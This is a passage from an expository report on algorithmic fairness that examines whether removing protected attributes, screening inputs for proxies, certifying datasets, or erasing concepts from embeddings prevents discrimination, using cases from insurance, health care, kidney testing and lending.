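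Insurers can still price by the type of car, the annual mileage, past convictions and the driver's job, all of which differ on average between men and women. In *Indirect Gender Discrimination and the 'Test-Achats Ruling'* (2015), Stephen McDonald, an economist at Newcastle University, compared quotes for otherwise similar drivers in different jobs. He found signs that insurers had raised prices for young drivers in mostly male jobs relative to those in mostly female jobs, as expected from omitted-variable bias.

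That mechanism can explain why a gap survived, but not easily why it nearly quadrupled. A model that isn't given the driver's sex would normally reproduce only part of the old difference. British premiums also rose generally over the period, and the men and women being compared drove different cars and had different records, so the figures combine several changes. They are good evidence that the ban failed to equalize average premiums, but weak evidence that it caused the wider gap.

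### A health score with the wrong target

The cases so far concerned whether the inputs still contained information about the attribute. A widely used US health algorithm did not take race as an input, but it disadvantaged Black patients for a different reason. Hospitals used its score to choose patients for a program of extra care, and patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found that Black patients at that threshold in a large hospital had 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. They estimated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of automatically qualifying patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

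The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost over the following year, and it did so about equally well for Black and white patients. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The algorithm gave low scores to sick patients who received little treatment because their care cost less.

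Changing the race column could not have fixed this, because the model already excluded race, and adding it would have helped the model predict an unequal pattern of spending more exactly. When the researchers trained a model to predict the number of active chronic conditions instead of spending, the Black share of the highest-scoring group rose from 14.1 to 26.7 percent. Both models excluded race, so an input certificate would have been identical for the two.

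### Where removal narrowed a gap

Removing a protected attribute is most likely to narrow a gap between groups when the attribute itself was widening the gap and the remaining inputs reveal little about it. Kidney testing in the United States is a clear example. Laboratories estimate how well a patient's kidneys work from age, sex and the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. An equation introduced in 2009 also multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black, which made Black patients' kidneys look healthier. Patients can start to build up waiting time for a transplant when their estimate falls to 20. A Black patient whose estimate would otherwise have been 18 got nearly 21, and had to wait longer to start building up that time.

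Inker, Eneanya and colleagues published a replacement formula for estimating kidney function without race in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (2021). From January 2023, the national transplant network required hospitals to restore the waiting time that Black patients had lost because of the old formula. The Associated Press reported that more than 14,000 people had moved up the list by spring 2024.

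The new equation has only three inputs, and they reveal much less about a patient's race than a loan file or an X-ray does, so removing race also removed most of the adjustment for it. The change also reduced accuracy. Compared with direct measurements of kidney function, the old creatinine equation's estimates were about 4 points too high for Black patients and nearly right for everyone else. The new equation's estimates were about 4 points too low for Black patients and about 4 points too high for everyone else. The gap in access to transplants narrowed partly because the errors had reversed direction.

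The loan example with the job variable had the same structure, because a single yes/no input could recover only part of the effect of group membership. But in the college example, race corrected a biased measurement, so deleting race removed the correction.

Facebook's modified tool is a less clear-cut case. In January 2021, when Zang used lists of Asian voters as the source, Asians made up 68 percent of the overlap between the original tool's audience and a reference sample that was one third Asian. The modified tool did not significantly overrepresent them in that test, but it had a year earlier, when the settlement's list of excluded inputs was already in force. Something else must have changed between the two tests, and an outsider who knew only which inputs Facebook had excluded could not have predicted either result.

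## Can each input be screened for acting as a proxy?

The lenders, platforms and insurers in these cases dropped a hand-picked attribute or list of inputs. An auditor could instead test every input separately and reject only those that penalize a protected group without good reason. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues proposed such a procedure, the Input Accountability Test, in *Algorithmic Accountability*, later retitled *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts* (2020) for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal. Their test is probably the strongest argument for input review, because it replaces intuitions about suspicious inputs with a calculation that anyone with the data can repeat.

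### From a height requirement to a regression

The test comes from *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, a 1977 Supreme Court case about women who had applied to be prison guards. The prison required a minimum height and weight, arguing that guards need strength and that bigger people tend to be stronger. The Court accepted that strength could be a legitimate requirement. But the prison had not shown how height and weight related to the strength the job demanded, and the Court noted that the prison could have tested strength directly.

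Bartlett and colleagues illustrate the problem with six men and six women who apply for a prison job that requires a strength of 60 out of 100. All the men meet the height requirement and none of the women do, so the prison accepts some men who are too weak and rejects some women who are strong enough. If the prison measures muscle mass instead, it still makes four mistakes, but it wrongly accepts one man and one woman and wrongly rejects one of each. So muscle mass is an inaccurate proxy for strength, but it isn't biased against women.

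With real data, the auditor proceeds in three steps:

1. She establishes that the target is a legitimate business need. For loans, courts have accepted creditworthiness. They have not accepted a borrower's reluctance to shop around, although it helps to predict the lender's profit.
2. She takes records in which both the input and the target are known, and regresses the input on the target: Height = *c* + *α* · Strength + *ε*. The residual *ε* is the part of a person's height that strength does not explain.
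3. She regresses the residual on the protected attribute: *ε* = *β*₀ + *β*₁ · Female + noise. The input passes if *β*₁ is not significantly different from zero.

The auditor puts height on the left side of the regression, even though the prison wants to predict strength from height, because this lets her compare men and women of equal strength. An input can correlate with sex and still pass the screen, as long as strength accounts for all of the correlation. For a cut-off such as "at least 5 feet 10 inches", she uses a logistic regression, and the residual is the actual result (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability of meeting the cut-off.

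The lender or employer must drop any input that fails. Bartlett and colleagues considered keeping such inputs and correcting them with Pope and Sydnor's averaging method, but they object that this adds prediction error and may leave the bias in place. In their example, wealthier students, who are mostly white, score higher on a college admissions test because they pay for preparation. Averaging race out of the prediction barely helps, because only the test score then varies between applicants, so their ranking stays the same.

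### Eight hundred simulated guards

Bartlett and colleagues illustrate the test with a simulated prison that has 800 guards, 256 of them women. Strength averages 68 for men and 62 for women, and women are about 5 inches shorter than men of the same strength. The prison sets a height cut-off of 5 feet 10 inches, aiming to be 80 percent sure that anyone who passes is strong enough. Among 1,200 simulated applicants, 93 percent of the women and 61 percent of the men fail. These rates alone don't show that the rule is biased, since the women are also weaker on average, so the auditor runs the test on the guards' records.

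| Input | Compared with | Women's average residual minus men's | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height cut-off | Strength | −35 percentage points | Fails |
| Muscle-mass cut-off | Strength | −1.3 percentage points | Passes |
| Muscle-mass score | Strength | −0.4 points | Passes |
| Manager's performance rating | Muscle-mass score | −8.9 points | Fails |
| Muscle-mass cut-off, 2 million guards | Strength | −0.13 percentage points | Fails at the usual significance level |

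After accounting for strength, women meet the height cut-off 35 percentage points less often than men. The muscle-mass score is strength plus random error, so it correctly passes. These properties were built into the simulated data, so the simulation demonstrates the arithmetic but does not show how many real inputs would pass.

### The case against judging by outcomes

Bartlett and colleagues think that judging an algorithm by its outcomes can permit illegitimate discrimination. They cite a tool from Richard Berk's team that predicts whether defendants released before trial will be arrested for a violent crime. The team tuned it so that released defendants of every race had the same re-arrest rate. Because the underlying rates differed by race, the tool had to release more white defendants who would be arrested again and detain more minority defendants who would not. A regulator who checked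 only for equal re-arrest rates would approve it.

They also object that courts would reject the corrections. New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because of a racial disparity in the scores. White and Hispanic firefighters sued, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court ruled that the city had discriminated by race. Bartlett and colleagues see little legal difference between discarding those results and adjusting an algorithm's outputs by race. If an unbiased model still leaves a gap, they would address it openly with subsidies, such as federal mortgage programs for people on low and moderate incomes.

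The *Ricci* argument is strong against changing results by race, but much weaker against measuring them. A regulator who runs Gillis's outcome test only compares prices, and a lender that does badly could respond by finding a better input. Gillis also cites legal scholars, including Jason Bent, who think some race-conscious adjustments could survive *Ricci*. The Input Accountability Test itself includes an outcome comparison. The muscle-mass cut-off passes the test because men and women of equal strength meet the cut-off about equally often.

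### When the target is hard to measure

The auditor needs records of the target, but employers and lenders use proxies because they can't observe the target in new applicants. Even their past records are incomplete, since they have results only for the people they accepted.

The records may also be biased, as in the health algorithm that used the cost of care to stand for illness. If the recorded target understates women's strength, an input that understates it in the same way can pass. Bartlett and colleagues suggest repeating the test with another measure of the target. In their simulation, managers underrate strong women, and comparing the ratings with muscle mass reveals this. But muscle mass is unbiased there by design, and an auditor with two conflicting measures may not know which to trust.

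Even random error in the target can distort the result. Suppose the prison's strength exam has the same random error as the muscle-mass score, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The exam is then a less reliable guide to muscle mass, so the regression predicts everyone's muscle mass to be closer to the overall average. Women, who are weaker on average, tend to fall below their predicted muscle mass, and men tend to exceed theirs. The resulting gap is about 1.3 points, which is enough for muscle mass to fail the screen in most samples of 800 guards, even though it is as fair a measure as before.

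The test also can't show whether an employer has demanded more than the job requires. If the prison requires a strength of 80 when 60 is enough, an exam that measures strength perfectly will pass the test, but the cut-off will exclude women who could do the job. Bartlett and colleagues therefore want a separate check on the cut-off. They rely on *Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority*, a case about a rule that transit police applicants run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes. The appeals court held that a cut-off with a discriminatory effect must measure the minimum qualifications for the job.

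### Inputs that pass separately but work together

With enough data, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. In the last row of the table, muscle mass fails in a sample of 2 million because of a chance difference of about a tenth of a percentage point. Bartlett and colleagues suggest following up such failures with the "d-value", which here is the chance that the input puts a random woman at a disadvantage compared with a random man. The d-value is essentially an AUC. For muscle mass it is about 50 percent, so they treat the failure as an artifact of the sample size.

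Differences that are too small to matter in one input can add up across many. Suppose a lender has 2,000 independent yes/no inputs, each "yes" for 51 percent of one group and 49 percent of the other, and related to default only through group membership. Each has a d-value of about 51 percent, close to the value reported for an unbiased muscle-mass score in a sample of 800. With 800 records, roughly nine in ten of these inputs would also show no statistically significant difference between the groups. Yet counting the yeses across all 2,000 inputs is enough to identify a person's group correctly about 81 percent of the time.

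Two inputs can also reveal a person's group together when neither contains any information about it alone. Let *X*₁ be a coin flip. Let *X*₂ equal *X*₁ for everyone in group A and the opposite of *X*₁ for everyone in group B. Within each group, *X*₂ is also heads half the time, so neither input correlates with group membership. But anyone who sees both inputs knows the person's group, because the two match only for people in group A.

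Suppose group A has a 15 percent risk of default, group B has a 5 percent risk, and nothing else affects default. Neither coin alone predicts default, so each residual is the coin itself, which is unrelated to the group. Both inputs pass, however many records the auditor has. A linear regression on the two coins would find nothing either. But a decision tree that splits on *X*₁ and then *X*₂ would reproduce the whole 10-point gap.

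*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022), by the computer scientist Michael Tschantz, gives a less artificial example. The language someone speaks at home is much more informative about whether they are an immigrant once the country is known.

In their only paragraph on interactions, Bartlett and colleagues say that an auditor could in principle repeat the test on functions of several inputs, but that a full treatment is beyond the scope of the article. The suggestion works here if she thinks to test whether *X*₁ equals *X*₂. That combined input is group membership itself, and it fails with a coefficient of 0.97. But 40 inputs form 780 pairs and 9,880 triples, and an attribute may depend on three inputs even though every pair passes. At the usual 5 percent significance level, about 39 of the 780 pairs would fail by chance even if none were biased. The test is therefore much better suited to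 a short scorecard than to the machine-learning models for which Bartlett and colleagues propose it.

### Searching inside the model

An auditor who can read the finished model doesn't have to try every combination of inputs, because she can look for the ones the model actually computes. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, developed a method for this. They treat a model as a program and split it into a component and the rest of the program that uses the component's result. The model has "proxy use" of race if some component meets two conditions:

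- Its result is strongly associated with race. They measure this from 0 (independent) to 1 (each perfectly predicts the other).
- It influences the output. They measure this as the chance that the decision changes if the component's result is replaced with its result for another random person.

The auditor sets a threshold for each condition, and the algorithm lists every component that meets both thresholds. In the two-coin example, no single split in the decision tree is associated with the group. But the whole tree also counts as a component, and its output identifies the group perfectly, so the algorithm lists it.

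The method can also find a proxy that is not visible in the outcomes. In one of the paper's examples, a bank uses zip codes to favor white applicants, then hides the pattern by also offering loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing. The offers are no longer associated with race, but the program still contains a step that sorts applicants by race.

Datta and colleagues tried the method on census data often used in fairness research, with predicted income standing in for a loan decision. They removed gender and trained a decision tree, which split first on relationship status, whose possible values included "husband" and "wife". On Japanese credit records, the first split was whether the applicant was unemployed, which was only weakly associated with gender. They note that a lender might justify using unemployment as a business necessity, and the algorithm leaves that judgment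 to a person.

The auditor needs the model's code, a dataset that includes the protected attribute, and the developer's cooperation. The result depends on how the program is written, and Datta and colleagues prove that no definition of proxy use based only on what a program computes can satisfy four properties they consider natural. They acknowledge that a developer could deliberately evade the search. They contrast their method with one by Adler and colleagues that doesn't require access to the code. That method obscures the proxies in the data and measures how much accuracy the model loses, but it works only if the chosen algorithms can learn how the proxies relate to the other inputs.

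Scale is the other obstacle, since the number of components grows exponentially with the size of the program in the worst case. The search can also miss components that have a weak influence individually but a strong one together, as in a file full of faint clues. The implementation handled linear models, decision trees, random forests and rule lists, but Datta and colleagues left deep learning to future work.

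### What counts as a proxy

These methods can disagree about the same input because they define a proxy differently. Tschantz compared the definitions in earlier work and found that they conflict:

- **Correlation.** An input is a proxy for an attribute if the two are correlated. By this definition, a genetic test for sickle cell disease is a proxy for race, although a doctor uses it because it detects the disease.
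- **Prediction in both directions.** Datta and colleagues also require that the attribute predict the input. In a gym with separate locker rooms, the room someone uses is a proxy for sex. The locker number is not, because it reveals a person's sex but sex does not reveal the number.
- **Causation.** Kilbertus and colleagues require the attribute to be a cause of the input. An employer might ask applicants to gather shopping carts in order to avoid people with high medical costs. Willingness to do so would not count as a proxy for those costs, because good health causes both.
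- **The reason for use.** For Prince and Schwarcz, proxy discrimination occurs when an input is useful to a firm at least partly because it is associated with the protected attribute.

Even under a single definition, whether an input counts as a proxy can depend on the population, because correlations vary between populations. Tschantz imagines an input that is unrelated to the attribute worldwide but strongly correlated with it in Atlanta, where most of the model's users are. He concludes that no definition is clearly correct, and that a ban on proxy discrimination as such must either use an artificially narrow definition or rule out almost all classification. An input rule therefore has to state which relationship it prohibits, as the Input Accountability Test does. This gives the test an advantage over a rule that simply bans "close proxies".

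### Gillis's objections

Gillis doubts that anyone can reliably separate the part of an input that stands in for race from the part that helps predict default. She shows that intuition is a poor guide to which inputs are proxies. She reports that ordinary loan variables predicted more accurately than zip code areas whether a Boston borrower was Black. However, one sentence in her article gives the higher AUC to zip code areas, at 0.86 compared with 0.79 for the loan variables.

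Gillis also objects that somebody has to decide which inputs belong on a preapproved list. If the criterion is whether an input predicts default, the algorithm can identify suitable inputs better than a regulator can. If only traditional credit variables qualify, people with little credit history remain shut out. Bartlett and colleagues proposed judging inputs by an economic model of repayment, based on factors such as debt, income, wealth and living costs. Gillis replies that nobody knows the true model. For example, research on very small loans in developing countries suggests that people default less when they repay in public, because their reputation is at stake. If the regulator's model omits factors that matter more in minority communities, the approved list could increase bias.

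Bartlett and colleagues can answer part of this. Their test requires no intuition about which inputs are suspicious, and it separates the two parts of an input when good data on the target exist. They accept that dropping inputs may reduce accuracy but argue that US law has long made that trade-off. They also expect the rule to push firms toward better measures, as *Dothard* pushed the prison toward a strength test.

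They have more difficulty with Gillis's claim that even traditional credit inputs would probably fail, leaving lenders unable to set individual prices. The earlier loan example supports her when changing jobs adds 2 percentage points to the risk of default and group membership adds nothing. Changing jobs is then a cause of default, but it still fails the Input Accountability Test. Default is rare and mostly a matter of chance, so it explains almost none of the variation in who changed jobs. Adjusting for it narrows the gap in job changing between the groups only from 50 to 49.9 percentage points.

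If the auditor could use each borrower's true risk as the target, the residual in this example would be zero and the input would pass. Bartlett and colleagues recommend moving in that direction, for instance by estimating creditworthiness from a borrower's cash flow instead of recorded defaults. That should help, but whether an input as ordinary as job history passes would then depend on how well someone had estimated a risk that no lender can observe.

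## Can an attribute be proved absent from a whole dataset?

Screening inputs one at a time misses what they reveal together. An auditor can avoid this by trying to predict the protected attribute from all the inputs at once. If even the best possible predictor does little better than guessing, no model that uses those inputs can treat the groups very differently. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) bases a certificate on this idea. The auditor needs the data but not the lender's model, so the lender can keep the model secret. In principle, the certificate also covers any other model trained on the same data.

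### From a guess about the group to a limit on the gap

The certificate scores predictors by their balanced error rate (BER), the average of a predictor's error rates in the two groups. A coin toss has a BER of 0.5 and a perfect predictor has a BER of 0. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because if 90 percent of applicants are white, always guessing "white" is right 90 percent of the time. That guess has a BER of 0.5, because its error rate is 0 for white applicants and 1 for minority applicants.

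The proof treats the lender's decisions as guesses about the group. Suppose the lender approves a share *a* of the majority and a smaller share *b* of the minority. An observer who sees only the decisions guesses "majority" for everyone approved and "minority" for everyone rejected. The observer is wrong about the rejected part of the majority, 1 − *a*, and the approved part of the minority, *b*. The guess therefore has

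BER = ((1 − *a*) + *b*) / 2 = (1 − (*a* − *b*)) / 2

If the minority has the higher approval rate, the observer reverses the guess, and the gap becomes |*a* − *b*|. Since the lender's model computes its decisions from the inputs, this guess is itself a way of predicting the group from the inputs, and it cannot beat the best one. So

|*a* − *b*| ≤ 1 − 2 × (lowest achievable BER)

If the lowest achievable BER is 0.45, no model can produce a gap of more than 10 percentage points. The same limit applies to any hidden attribute, including whether a case is a test.

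The largest possible gap grows quickly as inputs are added. With one of the 60/40 inputs from the earlier loan file, the lowest BER is 0.4 and the gap can reach 20 points. With 20 such inputs it can reach about 63 points, and with 100 about 96. In the Boston mortgage file, the AUC for age is 0.84. If the predictor's scores follow bell curves of equal width in both groups, that AUC corresponds to a BER of about 0.24 and a possible gap of about 52 points, and a certificate that allows a gap that large is useless to a regulator.

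Feldman and colleagues tied their threshold to the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US employment regulators use. Under this rule, a selection process is suspect if it selects one group at less than 80 percent of the rate for another. At exactly 80 percent, *a* is 1.25*b*, the gap is *b*/4 and the BER is 1/2 − *b*/8. For example, approval rates of 50 and 40 percent have a gap of 10 points, and both formulas give a BER of 0.45. If the best predictor's BER is above the threshold, the auditor certifies the data.

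This threshold is hard to use when selection is rare. If an employer hires 1 percent of minority applicants, the threshold is 0.49875. An auditor whose predictor guesses each group about half the time would need roughly 600,000 test records to distinguish that from a coin toss. Feldman and colleagues point out that an employer could exploit this by interviewing many minority applicants without hiring them, which lowers *b*.

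The threshold also depends on a value of *b* taken from past decisions, and a new model may select fewer people. Suppose the past rate was 40 percent and the lowest BER is 0.46, so the data pass. The two groups' approval rates can then differ by at most 8 points. A lender that approves 40 percent of the minority can approve at most 48 percent of the majority, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But a stricter lender could approve 10 percent of the minority and 18 percent of the majority, which stays within the 8-point limit but breaks the four-fifths rule because the ratio is only 0.56.

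### A failed search is not a proof

The bound uses the lowest BER that any predictor can achieve, but an auditor can only train some predictors. If her best one has a BER of 0.48, she knows that the lowest achievable BER is at most 0.48, but the certificate requires it to be at least 0.48. As with usable information, what she can conclude depends on which predictors she can use.

In the two-coin example from the previous section, each coin alone is unrelated to the group, but the two match only for members of group A. A linear predictor has a BER of 0.5 on this file, which would wrongly imply that no model can produce a gap. But a decision tree has a BER of 0, and a lender who uses one could approve all of group A and none of group B.

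Feldman and colleagues argue that progress in machine learning also helps the auditor, because a better learning algorithm is a more sensitive detector. This is a fair point about repeated audits, but it is less reassuring for a certificate issued once, since a lender could later train a stronger model on the certified data.

Failing the certificate also doesn't prove that a model discriminates. The limit describes the rule that separates the groups most, but a lender wants to predict default. In the earlier loan example where group membership has no effect on default, the lowest BER is 0.25, so some rule could produce a 50-point gap between the groups. But changing jobs raises the risk of default only from 5 to 7 percent, so a lender that accepts any risk below 10 percent approves everyone.

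### Repairing the data

When a dataset fails the test, Feldman and colleagues propose to repair it. For each numerical input, the auditor ranks people within their own group, then gives everyone at the same rank the same new value, the median of the groups' values at that rank. In their invented example, women's exam scores average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A woman who scored 750 and a man who scored 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both get 625. The order within each group stays the same, and no one can infer a person's sex from the repaired score alone. The auditor can also move scores only part of the way, which leaves the lender more information.

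They tested the certificate and the repair on three datasets: promotion exams for 118 firefighters from the *Ricci* case, 1,000 German credit records with age as the protected attribute, and 48,842 US census records with gender. For each dataset, they made 20 versions repaired to varying degrees and used three standard algorithms to predict both the protected attribute and the outcome. None of the versions that passed the certificate had a selection ratio much below 0.8, although a few close to the threshold fell slightly short. This is encouraging, but all three algorithms were fairly simple, and the same three made both kinds of prediction.

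The loss of usefulness from a full repair varied widely between datasets. Feldman and colleagues measured usefulness as one minus the BER for predicting the outcome. On the census data, it fell from about 74 to 72 percent. On the German credit data, it fell from about 72 to 50 percent, which is no better than guessing.

Repairing inputs one at a time also doesn't remove what they reveal in combination. Each coin in the two-coin file already has the same distribution in each group, so the repair would change nothing, and a decision tree could still use both coins to identify everyone's group. The lender also has to know each applicant's group to adjust the scores, which a rule against using race or sex may forbid. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge the tension with *Ricci*.

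The toolkit AIF360 offers a method called Disparate Impact Remover. *BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025) reports finding no description of the method's general approach or its notion of fairness in the toolkit's online documentation. A developer who relies on that documentation could easily mistake the method's repair of individual columns for a guarantee about the whole dataset.

### Guarantees that cover every predictor

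An auditor can calculate the lowest achievable BER if the data are simple enough. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) simplifies the data by using a decision tree to sort people into a limited number of cells and giving everyone in a cell an identical record. Suppose a tree has three cells, which hold 50, 30 and 20 percent of one group and 40, 30 and 30 percent of the other. A rule that approves only the first cell produces a 10-point gap in approval rates. No model can produce a larger gap, however powerful it is, because it cannot tell apart two people in the same cell.

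The auditor estimates these shares by counting people in data that the tree did not train on, then adds a margin for sampling error to get a limit on the gap that holds with 95 percent confidence. On a set of health records with age as the protected attribute, a model trained on one version of the data made predictions with 79.3 percent accuracy. Its measured gap was 26.2 points, and the certified limit was 39.1. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 other models on the same records, half of them to make the gap as large as possible. All 24 stayed below the limit, but some had larger gaps than the first model, so testing only that model would have underestimated how large the gap could be.

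On the main prediction tasks, the most accurate version came within 1.5 percentage points of the accuracy of a model trained on the original data. But the certified limits can be very loose. When the researchers reused the health data for other predictions, one version had a certified limit of 73 points but a measured gap of at most 20.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, let the user choose both the largest acceptable gap and the acceptable chance of exceeding it. Their method works in three steps:

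1. It uses most of the training data to learn a new version of the inputs that should keep the gap below the chosen limit.
2. It trains an adversary, a model whose only task is to predict the protected attribute from the new inputs.
3. It runs the adversary on held-out data and calculates an upper confidence limit on the gap. If that exceeds the user's limit, the method returns "No Solution Found".

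They ran it 20 times at each setting on three datasets and allowed a 10 percent chance of failure. The gap stayed within the chosen limit in at least 90 percent of runs. Several older methods met the limit on validation data but often exceeded it on new data. *FARE* also kept gaps within the limits, but the values it certified were often several times larger than the target.

The tighter limits require an extra assumption, that the auditor has the best possible adversary. Luo and colleagues prove their guarantee under this assumption, then approximate the adversary with a trained model. As with Feldman's certificate, a predictor the auditor hasn't tried could still predict the attribute. Their method probably gives developers more useful data, but a regulator who distrusts the data's users has better reason to rely on the cell counts.

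### Erasing a concept from a model's representation

Language and image models turn each input into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that other programs can use. Deleting one of these numbers rarely removes an attribute, because the model usually spreads the information over many of them. Concept erasure alters the whole embedding so that a given class of predictors can no longer recover the attribute from it.

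Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, solved this problem exactly for linear predictors, which add up the numbers with fixed weights. They proved that no linear predictor can improve on a constant guess if and only if the average embedding is the same in every group. The reason is that a linear predictor's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average embedding. Their method makes the averages equal while changing the embeddings as little as possible:

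*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − E[*X*])

Here *W* rescales the embedding so that its numbers are uncorrelated and have equal variance, *P* picks out the directions that correlate with the attribute, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. For an attribute with two values, the method removes one direction. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that a common way to suppress a concept in generative models is a special case of LEACE for standardized data.

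Groups with equal averages can still differ greatly. Suppose a feature is 0 for everyone in group A, while half of group B has −1 and the other half has +1. Both groups average 0, so LEACE leaves the feature alone, but its absolute value reveals every person's group. A simple cut-off also partly separates the groups, since a lender that approves everyone above 0.5 approves half of group B and nobody in group A. LEACE therefore guarantees equal average scores but doesn't limit the gap in approvals.

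Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short biographies that BERT, an early language model, had turned into embeddings. After erasure, linear predictors did no better than guessing at a person's gender. The accuracy of a classifier that predicted people's professions fell only slightly, from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. The typical difference between men and women in how often it correctly identified their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers refitted the classifier to the erased embeddings, the difference rose to 0.158.

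Erasure can also test whether a model uses a concept. Erasing parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of a language model with 7 billion parameters raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing random directions had no visible effect. This difference is stronger evidence that the model uses parts of speech than an accurate predictor of them would be.

They doubt that anyone can extend the guarantee to all nonlinear predictors without destroying useful information, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. In the worst case, an embedding could contain the attribute in encrypted form, and no practical test would find it.

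### Erased overall but detectable within a diagnosis

Erasure can also fail for a reason unrelated to the predictor's power. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a hospital that shares embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The hospital wants to hide whether a patient had a chest tube, since that reveals past treatment. Among 19,237 X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, 88 percent of those with a tube showed pneumothorax, compared with 11 percent of those without.

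The diagnosis alone therefore reveals a good deal about the tube, and the hospital can't share the diagnosis without revealing this. The hospital needs to know whether the embedding reveals anything more. He and colleagues call this additional information conditional leakage and measure it by predicting tube status from the embedding among patients with the same diagnosis.

They prove that when the attribute and the diagnosis are associated, an embedding cannot have the same average for patients with and without the attribute both overall and within each diagnosis, unless it loses its linear information about the diagnosis. Suppose, for example, that a score for pneumothorax averages 1 for patients with the condition and 0 for everyone else, whether or not they have a tube. Patients with a tube then average 0.88 and patients without one average 0.11. LEACE has to close this gap of 0.77. If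 it keeps the 1-point difference between the diagnoses, it must give patients with a tube scores 0.77 lower than other patients with the same diagnosis.

The theorem also covers perfect erasure, where no predictor of any kind can read tube status from the embedding. If such an embedding still carried information about the diagnosis, it would reveal tube status to someone who knew the diagnosis. The same holds for credit when default rates differ between groups. A file with a lowest BER of exactly 0.5 could help a lender predict default only if its records were distributed differently between groups among people with the same repayment outcome.

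The X-ray results show that common audits can miss this:

| Test, with AUC | Before erasure | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting tube status among all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 |
| Predicting tube status among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 |
| Detecting pneumothorax with a linear model | 0.907 | 0.731 |

A linear predictor of tube status, tested on the data used to fit LEACE, had an AUC of exactly 0.5, as the method guarantees. The best attack on new patients reached 0.804, below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone. Tube status was still clearly detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, but an auditor who relied on either result would have found no excess leakage.

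The theorem accounts for only part of this leakage. An attacker limited to logistic regression, a linear method, reached 0.606 within diagnoses. Most of the remaining signal was therefore nonlinear, and LEACE is not guaranteed to remove nonlinear signal. The result also depends on one pair of attributes, and only 170 images showed a tube without pneumothorax.

He and colleagues also tested four image models on 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. In one pair, the permitted task was to detect smiling and the attribute to hide was high cheekbones. After LEACE, the AUC for the hidden attribute among people with the same task label averaged between 0.860 and 0.900, depending on the model. The attributes in most pairs were only weakly associated, so this mainly confirms that nonlinear predictors can still recover an attribute after linear erasure.

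The proposed remedy equalizes the averages within each diagnosis and leaves the overall difference alone. On the X-rays, this raised the AUC of the linear pneumothorax detector from 0.731 to 0.865, while conditional leakage barely changed, at 0.767. The new method discards much less task information than LEACE when the attribute and the task are closely related, but neither method stops a nonlinear attacker.

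### What a certificate requires and what it costs

Even an exact calculation of the lowest BER applies only to the population that supplied the data. In the three-cell example, the cells held 50, 30 and 20 percent of one group and 40, 30 and 30 percent of the other. In another city, they might hold 70, 20 and 10 percent of the first group and 20, 30 and 50 percent of the second. A lender there that approves only the first cell would have a gap of 50 points between the groups' approval rates, although the certified maximum was 10. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) prove in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that a representation cannot guarantee equal selection rates for every population if it allows any decision rule except treating everyone the same.

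The lender must also use only the certified inputs. If it buys shopping records a year later, those records and the existing columns may together reveal the group, as the two coins did. Dropping a column can also be unsafe. Lechner and colleagues show that the same feature can make a representation fairer alongside some features and less fair alongside others. The auditor therefore has to repeat the calculation whenever the list of inputs changes.

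A strict certificate also limits how accurate any model can be. Zhao and Gordon prove in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) that if a model selects two groups at equal rates, its error rates in the two groups must add up to at least the difference between their true rates. Suppose 30 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other would default, and a model predicts default for 25 percent of each. It must miss at least 5 percent of the first group and wrongly flag at least 5 percent of the second. Predicting 20 percent for both would move all 10 points of error to the first group. If the certificate allows the predicted rates to differ by 4 points, the minimum total error falls to 6 points.

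These errors are measured against the recorded outcomes, which may themselves be biased. Feldman and colleagues note that lower accuracy may be the desired result when past discrimination shaped the records. For the health algorithm that predicted the cost of care, for example, some of the lost accuracy would have come from predicting that Black patients would receive less treatment.

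## How does an outcome test reach a verdict, and when is the verdict wrong?

A certificate for a whole dataset limits what any model could do with it, whereas an outcome test measures what one model does. To reach a verdict, the regulator also has to decide whom to test the model on, which differences count and how large a difference is acceptable. Changing these decisions can turn a pass into a failure even if the model stays the same.

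### From prices to a finding of discrimination

In the first two stages of Gillis's test, the lender fixes its pricing rule and the regulator applies it to borrowers the lender has not seen. These stages are mostly calculation. In the third stage, the regulator judges whether the price differences between groups amount to discrimination. Gillis thinks the raw differences are rarely of interest, so the regulator either compares similar borrowers or compares the new rule with a baseline.

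To compare "similarly situated" borrowers, the regulator lists the characteristics that may legitimately affect the price, such as income and debt, and matches borrowers from different groups who share them. Only the price difference that remains after matching counts against the lender.

Choosing these controls is a value judgment. A longer list explains more of the gap, and a list of everything the model uses to predict default would explain all of it. Predicting default isn't enough to justify including a control, because the law forbids lenders from pricing by marital status even if it affects default. Credit scores are a hard case because, as Gillis notes, they may themselves be a source of disadvantage.

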